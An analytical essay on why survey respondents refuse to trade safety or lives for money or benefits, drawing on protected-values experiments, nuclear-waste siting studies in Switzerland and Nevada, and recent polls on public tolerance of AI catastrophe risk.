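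Students with more protected values accepted fewer losses when they named a limit (a correlation of −0.57) but more losses when they went down the list (a correlation of 0.38), which brought them closer to saving as many species as possible. Each student saw only one format, so the experiment does not show individual students changing their minds, and each group had only 37 students.

Bartels and Medin think that both groups cared about the fish in the same way but attended to different things. A request for a limit makes people think about whether to cause any harm at all. A list of numbers makes them compare losses with gains, and implies that the researcher expects a trade at some point. Bartels and Medin credit the psychologist Daniel Kahneman with the comparison to a person who may be reluctant to sell an heirloom at any price but, if she decides to sell, may insist on the best price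 out of respect for it.

Baron suggested instead that students who said no to every number may have preferred not to act, and those who said yes to every number may have preferred to act, whatever the quantities. The dilemmas were also tragic trade-offs, with species on both sides, so the data don't support the part of the heirloom comparison that involves money. Still, the results weaken the claim that indifference to quantity is a reliable sign of a protected value. They also suggest that some people gave up their refusal over the wheat because they were filling in a table of 16 probabilities.

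### Describing the same trade differently

Tetlock concluded in a 2003 review that people react to taboo trade-offs with outrage but often go along with them when someone redescribes them as tragic or routine. For example, people condemn a hospital administrator for putting a price on a child if they are told only that he saved a million dollars by refusing to pay for a boy's liver transplant. Many of them will sympathize if they are told that the money will save other patients, because he has then chosen between lives.

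Those people may still hold a rule against trading lives for money, whether or not the new description is true. If the money does save other patients, the original story left out an important fact and the rule never applied. If the hospital spends the money on a new lobby, the talk of "other patients' needs" misled them. Someone who accepts a higher risk of death after hearing that the savings will go to hospitals may still refuse to accept it for cash.

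The unit people have to answer in can also affect whether they refuse. *What's bad is easy* summarizes Tetlock's work as showing that a trade-off typically becomes taboo when people are asked to express a value such as freedom in an unfamiliar unit such as dollars. *New findings from the time trade-off for income approach* reports a survey on trading health against income, in which fewer people refused to trade when they answered in quality of life than in years of life, though many still refused. Damschroder, Ubel and colleagues (2007), in *An alternative approach for eliciting willingness-to-pay*, got fewer questionable answers by asking people what share of their financial resources they would pay. People who drop a refusal because the unit has changed were probably objecting to the unit or struggling with it.

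Tanner and Medin studied the effect of wording by adapting a well-known problem in which a disease threatens to kill 600 people. One program would save 200 for certain, and another has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. People tend to prefer the certain program when the outcomes are described as lives saved and the gamble when they are described as lives lost, even though the numbers are the same.

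In their version, 78 students read four environmental dilemmas, such as one about contaminated drinking water, and chose between acting and doing nothing. Acting sometimes had the certain outcome and sometimes the risky one. Afterwards the students said whether people should take each action "no matter how small the benefits". Tanner and Medin compared the 21 students who said this about at most one dilemma with the 31 who said it about three or four. The table gives the share of choices in favor of acting.

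| | Described as gains, acting is certain | Described as gains, acting is risky | Described as losses, acting is certain | Described as losses, acting is risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few protected values | 69% | 13% | 31% | 69% |
| Many protected values | 80% | 56% | 69% | 58% |

Students with few protected values reversed their preference when the wording changed. Those with many preferred acting in every version, and the wording had no significant effect on them. Careless people should be the easiest to sway, so this is evidence that protected values can be real rules. But the groups were small, with the 21 students spread over four versions, and only one of the four dilemmas taken separately showed a statistically significant difference between the groups. The students also stated their values after making their choices, and those who had just chosen to act may have been more inclined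 to say that people must act. The rule was a duty to act, whereas Dag's refusal of payment is a ban, so the experiment doesn't show that a ban would resist new wording equally well.

People whose answers change with the wording may not be careless. A post on The Experimental Philosophy Blog describes holding three convictions about a choice between a certain option and a gamble: that the certain option is right in one wording, that the gamble is right in the other, and that the right answer cannot differ between them. The three cannot all be true, but each can be stable, just as a visual illusion persists after the viewer learns that it is an illusion. A person who refuses a payment for danger but accepts a well-paid dangerous job may be in the same position, though Raz would argue that these choices are consistent.

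### Trading patients against patients

People also refuse to trade when no money is involved. In a person trade-off, a researcher might ask how many patients a hospital would have to cure of chronic pain to do as much good as curing 100 of paraplegia. Health economists use the answers to compare the value of treatments. In *Why People Refuse to Make Tradeoffs in Person Tradeoff Elicitations*, Damschroder, Roberts and colleagues (2007) describe two ways of refusing. Some people say that curing 100 patients of one condition is as good as curing 100 of the other, even if one condition is much less serious. Others say that it would take millions of cures of the less serious condition to do as much good.

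In *The validity of person tradeoff measurements*, Damschroder, Baron and colleagues (2004) asked 95 people to compare foot numbness, leg paralysis and quadriplegia. Refusals to trade were common, with 21 percent of the answers "equal" and 13 percent extremely high numbers. The rates were the same whether a computer or a face-to-face interviewer asked the questions. If people refused in order to look principled, they would probably refuse more often in front of an interviewer, though a sample of 95 could easily miss a modest difference.

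Damschroder, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2004), in *REFUSALS TO MAKE TRADE-OFFS*, tested whether people refuse to trade because they resent having to ration care. In an online survey of 1,754 people, half chose which of two treatment programs to fund, and half judged which of two already treated groups had benefited more. The second half were less outraged, as the researchers expected, but their odds of refusing to trade were nearly six times higher. For example, if one in ten people refused in the funding version, about four in ten would refuse in the other. The 2007 paper, which reports two trials with 2,400 people, also concluded that people refused less often the more the researchers pressed them to decide.

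This counts against the idea that most refusers are protesting against rationing. Some may have chosen "equal" as a quick answer to a question with no real consequences, since people who were less confident with numbers refused more often, and so did people who found the survey easy. But outrage still played a part, because in both versions the more outraged people were more likely to refuse.

Some of the "equal" answers are also not refusals. Damschroder, Roberts and colleagues (2005), in *Trading people versus trading time*, had 64 people think aloud while they answered. Some compared saving the lives of people with paraplegia with saving those of people who had been healthy. In that group, 68 percent mentioned principles such as equality or avoiding discrimination, compared with 5 percent when they traded years of life in paraplegia against years in full health. People who say that 100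 lives are worth 100 lives, whether or not the people saved can walk, have answered the question. People mentioned such principles less often when choosing between cures, so these principles do not explain why someone would rate a cure for foot numbness as highly as a cure for quadriplegia.

The researchers excluded two other people from the analysis as protesters. One called the questions about patients "disgusting" and compared them to asking "which child do you love more". Studies that remove such people cannot show whether their refusals would have held. People can also leave the sample during the survey. *Eliciting Distributive Preferences in Health Care Resource Allocation* describes questions that approached the number of patients in small steps, because respondents found it hard to name a number directly. Anyone who made an unexpected choice at the start could reconsider or leave.

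People who give way under pressure may still object to the choice. *'Like holding the axe on who should live or not'* reports interviews in which adults and adolescents considered how many years of a ten-year-old's life they would give up to spare the child from poor health. Most found the task offensive, and some were unwilling to trade at first, but a majority traded years when the child's condition was severe. One adult called it a horrible thought and added, "if I have to choose, I choose like this". Her answer is useful to a hospital that must divide a budget, because it shows what she would do if she had to choose, but it is not consent to a trade that nobody is forced to make.

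### A warning that the money is hypothetical

People answering a survey don't have to pay the amounts they choose, so some of the high values they put on lives may be exaggerated. Smeele and colleagues tested this in their organ-transplant experiment, in which 651 Dutch adults each made ten choices between policies for making more donor organs usable. The policies differed in how many of 2,000 patients on the waiting list would die (200 to 1,000), whether quality of life after a transplant would be moderate or good, and how much the monthly health premium would rise (5 to 20 euros). About a third of the participants got no warning. The others read a text urging them to treat the costs as real, and about half of those also answered a follow-up question about it.

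Without the short text about real costs, people would have paid 3.72 euros a month to prevent 100 deaths. With it they would have paid 2.79 euros, a quarter less, and with the follow-up question 2.39 euros, more than a third less. The amount they would pay for a better quality of life, about 21 euros, did not change significantly. The original price for preventing deaths may have been inflated. However, Smeele and colleagues acknowledge that the text may have steered people toward thinking about money, and without real payments for comparison, nobody can say which price was closer to the truth.

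The effect of the text on the penalty for exchanging lives or health for money is harder to interpret. The table gives the monthly amount that people would pay to avoid the exchange. A negative amount means they favored the exchange. The two figures for non-religious people who read the text are calculated from the published estimates.

| | No text | Text | Text and follow-up question |
|---|---|---|---|
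| Religious | €3.79 | −€0.57 | €0.70 |
| Not religious | −€2.90 | €1.37 | €2.03 |

Smeele and colleagues conclude that the text reduced the aversion of religious people and left other people largely unaffected. But in their estimates, the aversion of non-religious people rose by about as much. Thinking about costs might well weaken a religious objection, but it is not clear why it would create one in people who had none. With only about 100 religious people in each group and margins of error of several euros, chance may explain much of the pattern.

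The experiment also cannot show whether any individual stopped refusing to trade. The model estimates one price for lives in each group, so the fall could mean that everyone put a slightly lower price on lives, or that fewer people always picked the policy with the fewest deaths, whatever it cost. A count of such people in each group would help to distinguish these explanations.

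## Whether people object to the risk or to the payment

Even if Dag keeps refusing when the interviewer shrinks the risk, raises the payment and rewords the offer, he may not mind the danger much. The offer combines a rise of 2 in 10,000 in his risk of dying, a sum of money, someone who pays it, and an official who promises that the risk will be no larger than that. Dag has to accept or refuse the whole offer, so disliking any one part is enough reason to refuse.

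Anna's question is similar, since she wants the treatment but objects to patients having to pay for it. A refusal shows that a person will not tolerate the risk only if they object to the danger itself.

Researchers can identify refusals that aren't about the risk itself by offering the same risk without payment. Anyone who accepts the risk unpaid but refuses it with payment must object to something the payment introduced.

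### Paying Swiss communities to store nuclear waste

The economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked Swiss residents whether they would accept a nuclear waste store in their community, and then whether they would accept it if residents received compensation. The offers went up to 8,700 dollars a year per person. Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013), a blog post about their 1997 paper, gives the results of two surveys.

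| Residents asked | Would accept without payment | Would accept with payment |
|---|---|---|
| 305 | 50.8% | 24.6% |
| 206 | 41.0% | 27.4% |

In the larger survey, about 155 people would have accepted the waste without payment and about 75 would have accepted it if paid. At least 80 therefore changed their answer from yes to no, and the amount offered made no difference.

In the standard economic model this cannot happen, because money only makes an offer better. Let d be the importance a resident attaches to doing her share for the country, c the cost to her of living near the store, and m the value she puts on the money. She accepts the store

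- without payment if d − c ≥ 0
- with payment if d + m − c ≥ 0

A yes can turn into a no only if m is negative, or if the offer of money itself raises c or lowers d.

If the resident sees the money as a bribe, m is negative. She thinks it is shameful to take cash for exposing her neighbors' children to danger, so a bigger sum does not persuade her, which fits the results. She might still accept the store if the money went to the village school.

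The offer may also raise c by making residents suspect danger, since governments rarely pay people thousands of dollars a year without a reason. A resident who took 8,700 dollars a year as fair compensation, at 10 million dollars per statistical life, would infer that the store added 8.7 in 10,000 to her annual risk of death. That is several times the risk of dying on the roads, and before the offer she may have thought the danger negligible. A larger sum is both more attractive and more alarming, which can also explain the finding that the amount didn't matter.

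Frey and Oberholzer-Gee favor the explanation in which d falls. A country that uses nuclear power has to put the waste somewhere, and many residents may have agreed out of civic duty. An offer of payment leads them to judge the request as a business proposal. Economists call this crowding out, where an outside incentive weakens a motive people already had. In Sagoff's terms, the offer makes citizens think like consumers. But people who judge a business proposal should prefer a larger payment to a smaller one, and the Swiss residents did not respond to the amount. Perhaps even the largest sum was far below what they wanted, or some of them also felt bribed.

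All three explanations imply that the residents who changed their minds had found the original risk tolerable. If they took the payment as a sign of danger, they were refusing a larger risk than the one they had just accepted. Lim and Baron cite Frey's Swiss research as an example of people refusing to name any sum for a loss. At least 80 of the 305 residents turned down money, but they cannot have done so only to protect their safety.

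However, the first set of answers may have been too favorable. People can tell an interviewer that they would accept a waste store without having to live with one, and saying so sounds public-spirited. When the question was repeated with a new condition, some people may also have thought that the interviewer expected a different answer. Part of the drop may therefore have come from people who never wanted the store.

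### Tax rebates in Nevada

The US Department of Energy planned to bury highly radioactive waste under Yucca Mountain in southern Nevada. In 1987, researchers telephoned 1,001 Nevadans and asked whether they would accept the repository in return for a rebate of $1,000, $3,000 or $5,000 a year for 20 years. Howard Kunreuther, Doug Easterling and colleagues reported in *Public Attitudes Toward Siting a High‐Level Nuclear Waste Repository in Nevada* (1990) that none of these sums reduced opposition significantly.

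The largest rebate, 5,000 dollars a year, adds up to 100,000 dollars per person. At 10 million dollars per statistical life, 5,000 dollars a year would compensate for an extra 5 in 10,000 risk of death each year. Nuclear experts thought the repository's risks were very low, so by their estimates the offer was extremely generous.

Other offers also failed to win a majority. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Nuclear waste deal opposed* describes an election-year poll that tested federal tax credits of 2,000 or 5,000 dollars, 50 million dollars a year for the state, and money for schools or infrastructure. At most, a third of Nevadans would make a deal. Eric Herzik, a professor who commented on the results, had a feeling that people "can't be bought", but added, "they may not know what their price is". In a January 2017 poll reported by The Nevada Independent, 33 percent of likely voters favored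 storing waste at Yucca Mountain, and 58 percent opposed it. The polls differ too much to compare exactly, but the people willing to make a deal may largely be those who would accept the waste anyway.

In Nevada, unlike in Switzerland, the money did not increase opposition. Nevadans may have felt little civic duty for it to displace, because they had reason to think the site was chosen unfairly. In 1987 Congress dropped the other candidate sites and told the Department of Energy to study only Yucca Mountain. In the *1991 Nevada Survey*, 80.2 percent of respondents said they would vote against the repository and 15.4 percent said they would vote for it. More than 90 percent said that Nevadans should have the final say. Someone who thinks the decision belongs to her state may turn down a rebate whatever she thinks of the danger.

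Distrust was more closely connected with opposition than money was. Flynn, Mertz and colleagues, in *A Structural Model Analysis of Public Opposition*, used a 1989 telephone survey to estimate the links between five things:

- trust in the repository's managers
- fear of accidents
- expected gains, such as jobs and tax revenue
- expected losses, such as a damaged reputation and fewer tourists
- opposition to the repository

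Expected gains had little to do with opposition. Trust and fear were closely related to each other and to opposition, partly because distrustful and fearful people also expected the state's economy to suffer. The method measures how well the answers fit causes and effects that the researchers chose in advance, so it provides weak evidence on whether distrust makes people oppose the repository or opponents come to distrust its managers.

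The people living nearest to Yucca Mountain were less opposed than other Nevadans. In Nye County, where the mountain is, 43 percent would have voted against the repository and 37 percent for it, compared with 69 and 14 percent statewide. Many people there had worked at the government's nuclear test site or at an existing waste dump, or knew someone who had. County residents thought new jobs were more likely and rated the risks lower than other Nevadans did. Living close to the danger therefore cannot explain the stronger opposition elsewhere in the state.

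These surveys came from a state agency, in a state where almost all officials opposed the project. The Department of Energy, which wanted to build the repository, sponsored a review of nine of the questionnaires. Survey specialists at the University of Chicago found no fatal flaws, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Technical Evaluation of Available State of Nevada Survey Instruments* (1993). They praised the 1987 question about rebates but noted that the same sum means more to a poor household than to a rich one. They worried most about that survey's completion rate, which was only 37.4 percent. The interviewers also seem to have asked for a man in each household and spoken to a woman only if no man was at home.

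Distrust is hard to classify because it can be an objection to both the institution and the risk. Suppose officials say that a repository will add 1 in a million to each resident's yearly risk of death. One resident refuses because he thinks that officials hide accidents and that the real figure is 1 in 1,000. He objects to a risk a thousand times larger than the one in the question, and he might well accept 1 in a million if he believed it.

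Kunreuther, Easterling and colleagues concluded that the government should convince people that the risk is minimal and the site suitable before it mentions compensation. They suggested strict federal standards, local control over the repository's operation and a return to the fairer selection procedure in the original 1982 law.

Kunreuther and Easterling (1996), in *The role of compensation in siting hazardous facilities*, report that compensation can win public acceptance for more benign facilities such as landfills and prisons, but has serious limits for others. People who accept money to live near a prison evidently do not see every such payment as a bribe.

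### What protesters say they object to

Surveys that ask people to pay for something, such as cleaner air or protected wildlife, meet similar objections. Some people refuse to put a price on the good, as some protesters in the New England eagle survey did. People also say that the state or the polluter should pay, that taxes or bills are already too high, or that someone will waste the money.

The wording of the question sometimes leaves people no way to make these points except by refusing to pay. Dziegielewska and Mendelsohn (2007), in *Does "No" mean "No"?*, asked Poles whether they would pay a one-time tax increase to reduce deaths from air pollution. Interviewers explained that poor air caused about 15,000 deaths a year in a country of 38 million, and that a 25 percent cut in pollution would reduce this to 11,000, which lowers the average person's yearly risk of death by about 1 in 10,000.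 The introduction said that all Poles would have to bear the cost. Someone who thought that the factories and power stations should pay could express this only by refusing the tax, as would someone who did not care about the 4,000 deaths.

Dziegielewska and Mendelsohn had a way to distinguish objections to the risk from objections to the payment. They asked about eight kinds of damage from pollution, including deaths, lost visibility and harm to buildings and crops, and asked the whole sample about beliefs typical of protesters. They counted as protesters only the people who rejected every price, wrote zero for every kind of damage and held protest beliefs, who made up 27 percent of the sample. The payment was always a tax, while the benefits varied widely, so a person who refused all eight was probably objecting to the tax.

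Worries about how the money will be spent are harder to interpret. Atkinson and colleagues surveyed people about a plan to protect tropical wildlife by expanding the world's protected areas by 30 percent, with money from British income tax. In focus groups before the survey, several people feared that corruption and bad management would make the plan fail. The fear was reasonable, since conservation experts also complain of "paper parks" that are protected only in name. Suppose a woman would pay 40 pounds for a park that she was sure would work, but thinks it has only a one in four chance of working. Her correct offer would then be 10 pounds, which would reflect her opinion of the officials more than her love of wildlife. If she thinks the plan has no chance, her correct answer is zero, which an analyst may well count as a protest.

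In the survey about water shortages, people would have paid through their water bills, which earlier research had shown to cause resentment over company profits and the privatization of the industry. So a respondent could fear losing her water supply and still refuse to pay the company more. Atkinson and colleagues also report that protest is especially common when people are asked to pay for something they have always had for free.

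Some people vote against a tax because they think it would cost others more than the benefit is worth to them. Suppose a road scheme would cost every household 80 dollars in tax. One voter would pay 100 dollars for the safety it brings her, but she thinks most of her neighbors would value it at only 30. If she cares about her neighbors and respects their own view of what is good for them, she may vote no, and her vote would not show how much danger she would tolerate herself. Johannesson and colleagues argued in 1996 that people do weigh the cost to other voters in this way, and Messer, Poe and Schulze (2008), in *The Value of Private Risk Versus the Value of Public Risk*, designed an experiment to test the idea.

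Objections to a tax can also be moral rules. To measure protected values, Baron and Spranca asked whether the government should avoid paying for an activity with the tax money of people who disapprove of it. Someone who says yes may refuse to pay for a safety program because it would fund animal experiments. A researcher could correctly record an absolute moral rule but mistake it for a rule about the risk.

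The reasons people give for refusing to pay are not always why they refuse. Dziegielewska and Mendelsohn cite a 2000 study by Jorgensen and Syme, which found that people who agreed to pay also held protest attitudes. Frey and Pirscher later found the same in Germany. If many payers also think that the state should pay, that belief can't fully explain why others refuse. Some people who refuse may just have ticked the best-sounding reason, as Halstead and colleagues feared.

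In 2000, Morrison and colleagues asked protesters whether they would support the proposal if someone found an acceptable way to collect the money, and counted those who said yes and could afford it as supporters. This still relies on people to predict their own behavior. Changing the method of payment and seeing what they do would be more informative.

### Changing the payer and keeping the risk

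To apply this to Dag, researchers could describe a waste store that raises the yearly risk of death by 2 in 10,000. They would keep that risk the same in every version of the question and change the other parts of the offer one at a time.

| Version of the offer | Objection it should remove |
|---|---|
| Residents receive no payment | The money is a bribe, or spoils a civic duty |
| The money goes to the local school | It is wrong to take cash for oneself |
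| Every community receives the same sum, whatever its risk | The payment is a sign of danger |
| The company that produced the waste pays instead of taxpayers | Taxpayers should not have to pay |
| Local inspectors can shut the store down | The central government cannot be trusted |

A survey could vary Anna's question in the same way. She could pay for her 2 in 10,000 reduction in risk at a pharmacy, through a higher insurance premium or through a tax. If she buys the treatment at the pharmacy but rejects the tax, her zero was an objection to the tax.

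The 1987 Nevada survey already had part of this design. Its rebate question varied both the sum and whether the federal government or local groups would set safety standards. However, Argonne National Laboratory notes that the researchers did not release their data, so others could not use the data to test rival explanations.

If each person sees only one version, researchers can still work out the largest share of people who might refuse all of them. If 70 percent refuse when residents receive cash, 45 percent when the money goes to the school and 30 percent when there is no payment, at most 30 percent would refuse all three, because anyone who did would also refuse without payment. By the same reasoning, at most 49.2 percent of residents in the larger Swiss survey can have rejected the store both with and without money, although 75.4 percent did not accept it after hearing the offer of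 payment.

Showing every version to the same person would reveal exactly who refuses them all. But it would also tempt people to keep their answers consistent, as Baron and Leshner's wheat experiment suggests, and a series of improving offers could look like haggling. A compromise is to show each person one version at random and another later in the interview.

Distrust is the hardest objection to test, because changing the institution can also change how much danger people expect. If refusals fall when local inspectors take over, some people may have stopped objecting to the government, while others may now believe that the risk is 2 in 10,000. Interviewers can separate these effects by asking each person, after the description, how large they think the risk would be. Comparing refusals among people who give similar estimates under different institutions shows whether they object to the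 institution itself.

Another difficulty is that some versions of the question add a reason to accept the risk. A man who refuses cash but accepts the waste without payment may be doing it for his country. He tolerates a risk of 2 in 10,000 for that reason, but he might not tolerate the same risk for cheaper electricity.

People who refuse every version may be unwilling to bear the risk at any price, or they may object to something all the versions share, such as nuclear power. Researchers can test this by replacing the waste store with a different source of the same risk, such as a chemical plant or a new road.

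## Refusals in surveys about AI and catastrophe

Artificial intelligence (AI) might endanger everyone, whereas a nuclear waste store endangers the people who live near it. A person who says whether the risk from AI is worth taking therefore answers on behalf of other people as well as herself.

In 2025, Australian researchers asked 933 people about such a trade in the Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence (SARA). Half would not accept even a 1 percent risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer, according to *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026). Noetel, a psychologist who worked on the survey, compares this with expert estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100, which are 2 to 12 percent among forecasters with good records and 2 to 25 percent among AI researchers and company heads. Noetel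 concludes that even the lowest of these figures is far more than the public will tolerate.

That conclusion is fair for half of the public, because anyone who turns down a 1 percent risk would presumably turn down 2 percent on the same terms. But it doesn't follow that half of Australians reject every risk of catastrophe.

### Between 1 percent and zero

*New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (University of Queensland, 2026) dates the survey's technical report to November 26, 2025. Noetel paraphrases the question and does not list the answer options, but the word "even" in the paraphrase suggests that 1 percent was the lowest risk offered. If so, people who would accept some risk below 1 percent gave the same answer as people who would accept none.

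| Highest risk she would accept | Offered 1 percent | Offered 0.1 percent | Offered 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 percent | no | yes | yes |
| 1 in 60,000 | no | no | yes |
| None | no | no | no |

A limit of 1 in 60,000 is roughly the risk that a frequent flyer accepts. Noetel gives the risk of death on a commercial flight as 1 in 30 million, so someone who takes ten flights a year for 50 years runs a total risk of about 1 in 60,000. A 1 percent risk is 600 times larger. In the same survey, 94 percent of people expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Most of them would presumably accept some risk, but far less than 1 percent. Some may want no risk at all, since a person who wants AI to be perfectly safe would also say that it should be at least as safe as a plane.

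The answers also depend on what people took "catastrophe" to mean. Noetel says the risk from AI is at least 4,000 times higher than the risk from flying. Flying kills about 150 people a year, so the comparison implies some 600,000 deaths a year. A 2 percent chance that everyone dies by 2100 averages about 2.2 million deaths a year, and a 2 percent chance that a tenth of humanity dies averages about 220,000. Unless the survey defined the word, some respondents may have turned down a 1 percent risk of extinction and others a 1 percent risk of something like a very bad pandemic.

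The benefits on offer make it hard to explain the refusals as a judgment that no benefit could justify the risk. Jones's calculations show that a longer life can justify a risk that no amount of wealth could. Suppose a woman of 45 expects to live another 40 years, and AI would make that 60. If she counts only her own years, all equally, she should accept any risk of immediate death up to one in three. If each year counts 5 percent less than the year before, her limit is still about 9 percent. A 20-year-old who discounts the same way has a limit of between 2 and 3 percent, because the extra years are further off. All of these limits are above 1 percent, even without counting a solution to climate change.

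People who turned the offer down must therefore have had other reasons. They may have doubted that AI would deliver the benefits, or cared about the deaths of their children and the end of everything they know. They may also have thought that nobody is entitled to accept such a risk on behalf of eight billion others. Howard's 25-year-old could take the black pill without asking anyone, but a person who accepts a risk of catastrophe imposes it on everyone else.

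### Paying in years

Eighty percent of the Australian respondents would support delaying advanced AI for ten years if that cut the risk of catastrophe from 5 percent to 0.5 percent, and a majority would support even a 50-year delay.

Supporting a delay in AI means giving up time for a lower risk of catastrophe. About 60 million people die each year, so 600 million would die during a ten-year delay. If AI would have given each of them another 20 years, the delay loses 12 billion years of life. If a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, who have 40 years left on average, cutting its risk by 4.5 percentage points saves 14.4 billion years on average. By this rough count, which leaves out everyone not yet born, a ten-year delay is only just worthwhile, and a 50-year delay loses far more years of life than it saves.

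Most people would accept the 50-year delay anyway. They may care a lot about future generations, or not believe that AI would add 20 years to anyone's life. Many of them would die before the delay ended, so they would be giving up all the benefits for themselves. As with the Swedes who still said yes at 10,000 kronor, the survey can't show the most they would give up, and a person who never wanted advanced AI would give up nothing they wanted by accepting the delay.

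A member of the research team had already raised this concern in the comments on *Australians are concerned about AI risks*, which discusses the first SARA survey, from 2024. The team member did not know whether people would have answered differently if the trade-offs had been "more salient", for example if they had read what they would lose by putting safety first. The 2025 question about climate change and longer life mentions the benefits, but the question about delay, in Noetel's summary, mentions only the reduction in risk.

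The 80 percent's support for the plan also doesn't show that they find a 0.5 percent risk acceptable. Someone who thinks any risk of catastrophe is wrong should still prefer 0.5 percent to 5 percent if nobody offers her zero. If the same people answered both questions, at least 30 percent of the sample rejected a 1 percent risk but supported a plan that leaves a 0.5 percent risk. Some of them may have a limit between the two. The others chose the less bad of two options they found unacceptable.

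### Whose 1 percent?

Only 23 percent of the Australians trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe. When asked what stops people from using AI, 32 percent chose distrust of the companies that make it, and 57 percent chose privacy. When they had to choose, 74 percent feared too little regulation rather than too much.

Distrust on this scale makes the 1 percent hard to interpret, because a respondent may read "1 percent" and assume the real risk is 20 percent. Distrust caused the same problem with the official estimates of the danger from Yucca Mountain.

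American answers suggest that many people do think of much larger numbers. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), by the polling firm Bryson Gillette, covers 2,000 US adults who answered between September 29 and October 5, 2025. Two thirds of them thought that advanced AI was likely (a chance of 61 percent or more) to cause "significant harm to humanity" if companies developed it without proper safeguards, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*. The institute campaigns for limits on AI, and its title combines regulation and prohibition. A count of refusals has to separate the two, because someone who wants regulation may accept some risk under the right rules, while someone who wants prohibition may not accept any.

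Other people think there is no risk at all. Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025) reports an SMS poll of 3,543 Australians on October 2–4, 2025, in which a quarter believed AI presents a risk of human extinction within 20 years, up from a fifth in 2023. Taken literally, a one-in-a-million chance is a risk, and few people could be sure the chance is smaller. The three quarters who did not agree were probably treating a small chance as none, as some people did with the engineered wheat.

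The Australian polls suggest that fear of AI does not explain all the refusals. Half of one sample rejected a 1 percent risk of catastrophe, while only a quarter of another thought AI carried a risk of extinction. The polls worded their questions differently and sampled different people, and a catastrophe need not mean extinction. Even so, some of those who refused probably do not expect AI to kill anyone. They judged the hypothetical offer as it was described, as a survey about acceptable risk requires, and rejected it.

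Researchers would struggle to test for distrust here by changing the institution while keeping the risk the same. In Minderoo's *AI attitudes report* (2026), only 9 percent of 2,010 Australians surveyed online had heard of the country's AI Safety Institute or its National AI Plan. An offer in which the institute guarantees that the risk is 1 percent would mean little to the other 91 percent unless they were first told what the institute does.

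### Wrong whatever the benefits

A larger American survey came closer to the question psychologists use to find protected values, because it asked people to set the benefits aside. For *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, published by the University of Wisconsin-Madison, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 US adults online between October 7 and 16, 2025. Respondents rated statements on a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with "neither agree nor disagree" in the middle. The table combines the three points on each side of the middle.

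| Statement | Disagree | Neither | Agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regardless of the potential benefits, it is wrong to create artificial intelligence | 49.5% | 24.0% | 26.5% |
| Humanity should not have the power to create artificial intelligence | 46.2% | 24.9% | 28.9% |
| Creating artificial intelligence is a matter of right and wrong | 39.0% | 36.8% | 24.2% |
| Humanity has a moral obligation to take advantage of artificial intelligence | 43.8% | 29.6% | 26.7% |
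| Given the potential benefits, it would be irresponsible to not create artificial intelligence | 33.8% | 30.6% | 35.6% |

A quarter of Americans therefore say they reject AI whatever it might bring. Half of that quarter, 13.1 percent of the sample, agreed only "somewhat" that no benefit could be enough, and it is hard to know what that answer means. A person with an absolute rule should agree strongly, and 7.1 percent did.

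The answers to other questions also suggest that many people do not mean such statements absolutely. In the same survey, 59.4 percent at least somewhat agreed that using AI in science and technology will cross boundaries that should *never* be crossed. At least 32.9 percent of the sample therefore expected AI to cross such boundaries but did not agree that creating it is wrong whatever the benefits. And 26.5 percent did agree that creating AI is wrong, but only 19.5 percent opposed research that involves AI, so at least 7 percent called creating AI wrong without opposing the research. They may distinguish between building AI and studying it, but more likely they agreed with a strongly worded sentence without considering what it implies.

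The survey provides little evidence about people's views on catastrophe. Before the questions, Eom and colleagues described AI as the ability of machines to perform tasks that normally need human intelligence. They gave the examples of self-driving cars, photo applications that recognize faces, and applications that recommend music and films, and added that AI can serve medical research, the military and the police. After reading this, a respondent could call AI wrong because of lost jobs, surveillance or drones, and someone who feared extinction could decide not to call it wrong because she was thinking about film recommendations.

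Even if everyone had been thinking of a catastrophe, agreement with the statement would not show whether people were following a moral rule or had judged the risk too great for any benefit to justify. A woman who believes that AI will probably kill everyone can agree because she calculates that no benefit is worth it, but she would change her mind if the risk fell to one in a billion. To detect this, the researchers would have had to vary the risk as well as set aside the benefits, and the survey mentions no probability.

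### A moral objection to AI in general

*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper by the psychologist Victória Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, including Michael Inzlicht, examines people who object to particular uses of AI. Its latest version reports three surveys of representative samples of Americans, in which between 6 and 44 percent of people opposed a given application outright. The researchers then looked for three signs of a moral motive: consequence insensitivity (benefits would not change the person's view), quantity insensitivity and universalism. These match properties that Baron and Spranca had predicted for protected values.

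More than half of opponents showed these signs, so people who object absolutely make up at least 3 percent of the public for the least unpopular application and at least 22 percent for the most unpopular. An earlier version of the paper found that most opponents disregarded both risks and benefits for three of the four applications it covered: AI-generated art, AI companions and legal AI.

A single attitude explained people's answers about the different applications better than a separate concern about each one did. Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues infer that people have a general moral feeling about AI and find reasons for it afterwards. The statistics are better evidence that the answers are connected than that the feeling comes before the reasons. Someone who distrusts all AI companies, or thinks that AI does everything badly, would also give similar answers about art and legal advice,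 even though her reasons came first.

The best evidence that people meant what they said comes from a follow-up in which researchers gave earlier participants a task that AI could help with, some after 75 days and others after 573. People whose earlier answers were one standard deviation more moralized, roughly the gap between an average person and someone at the 84th percentile, used AI 42 percent less. Surveys about risk rarely include such a check, because researchers can't offer respondents a real 1 percent chance of catastrophe.

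The drop was also only partial, whereas a rule never to use AI would have produced no use at all. The result shows that moral answers predict reluctance. It doesn't show how many people would refuse AI whatever its benefits, or whether they would have made exceptions if an interviewer had asked for some, as many people did in Baron and Leshner's study.

### Is the objection reasonable?

The researchers are uneasy about what they found. Introducing Oldemburgo de Mello's essay *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most* (2026), Inzlicht complains that people hold strong opinions about AI that "they sometimes refuse to interrogate". He regards AI as a normal technology. He thinks people should moralize as little as possible and, when they do, let evidence change their minds. He grants that rules have their place, but says that a rule that ignores consequences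 can be badly wrong without its followers having any way to find out. People who condemn homosexuality as an abomination, for example, will not reconsider when they learn that it harms nobody.

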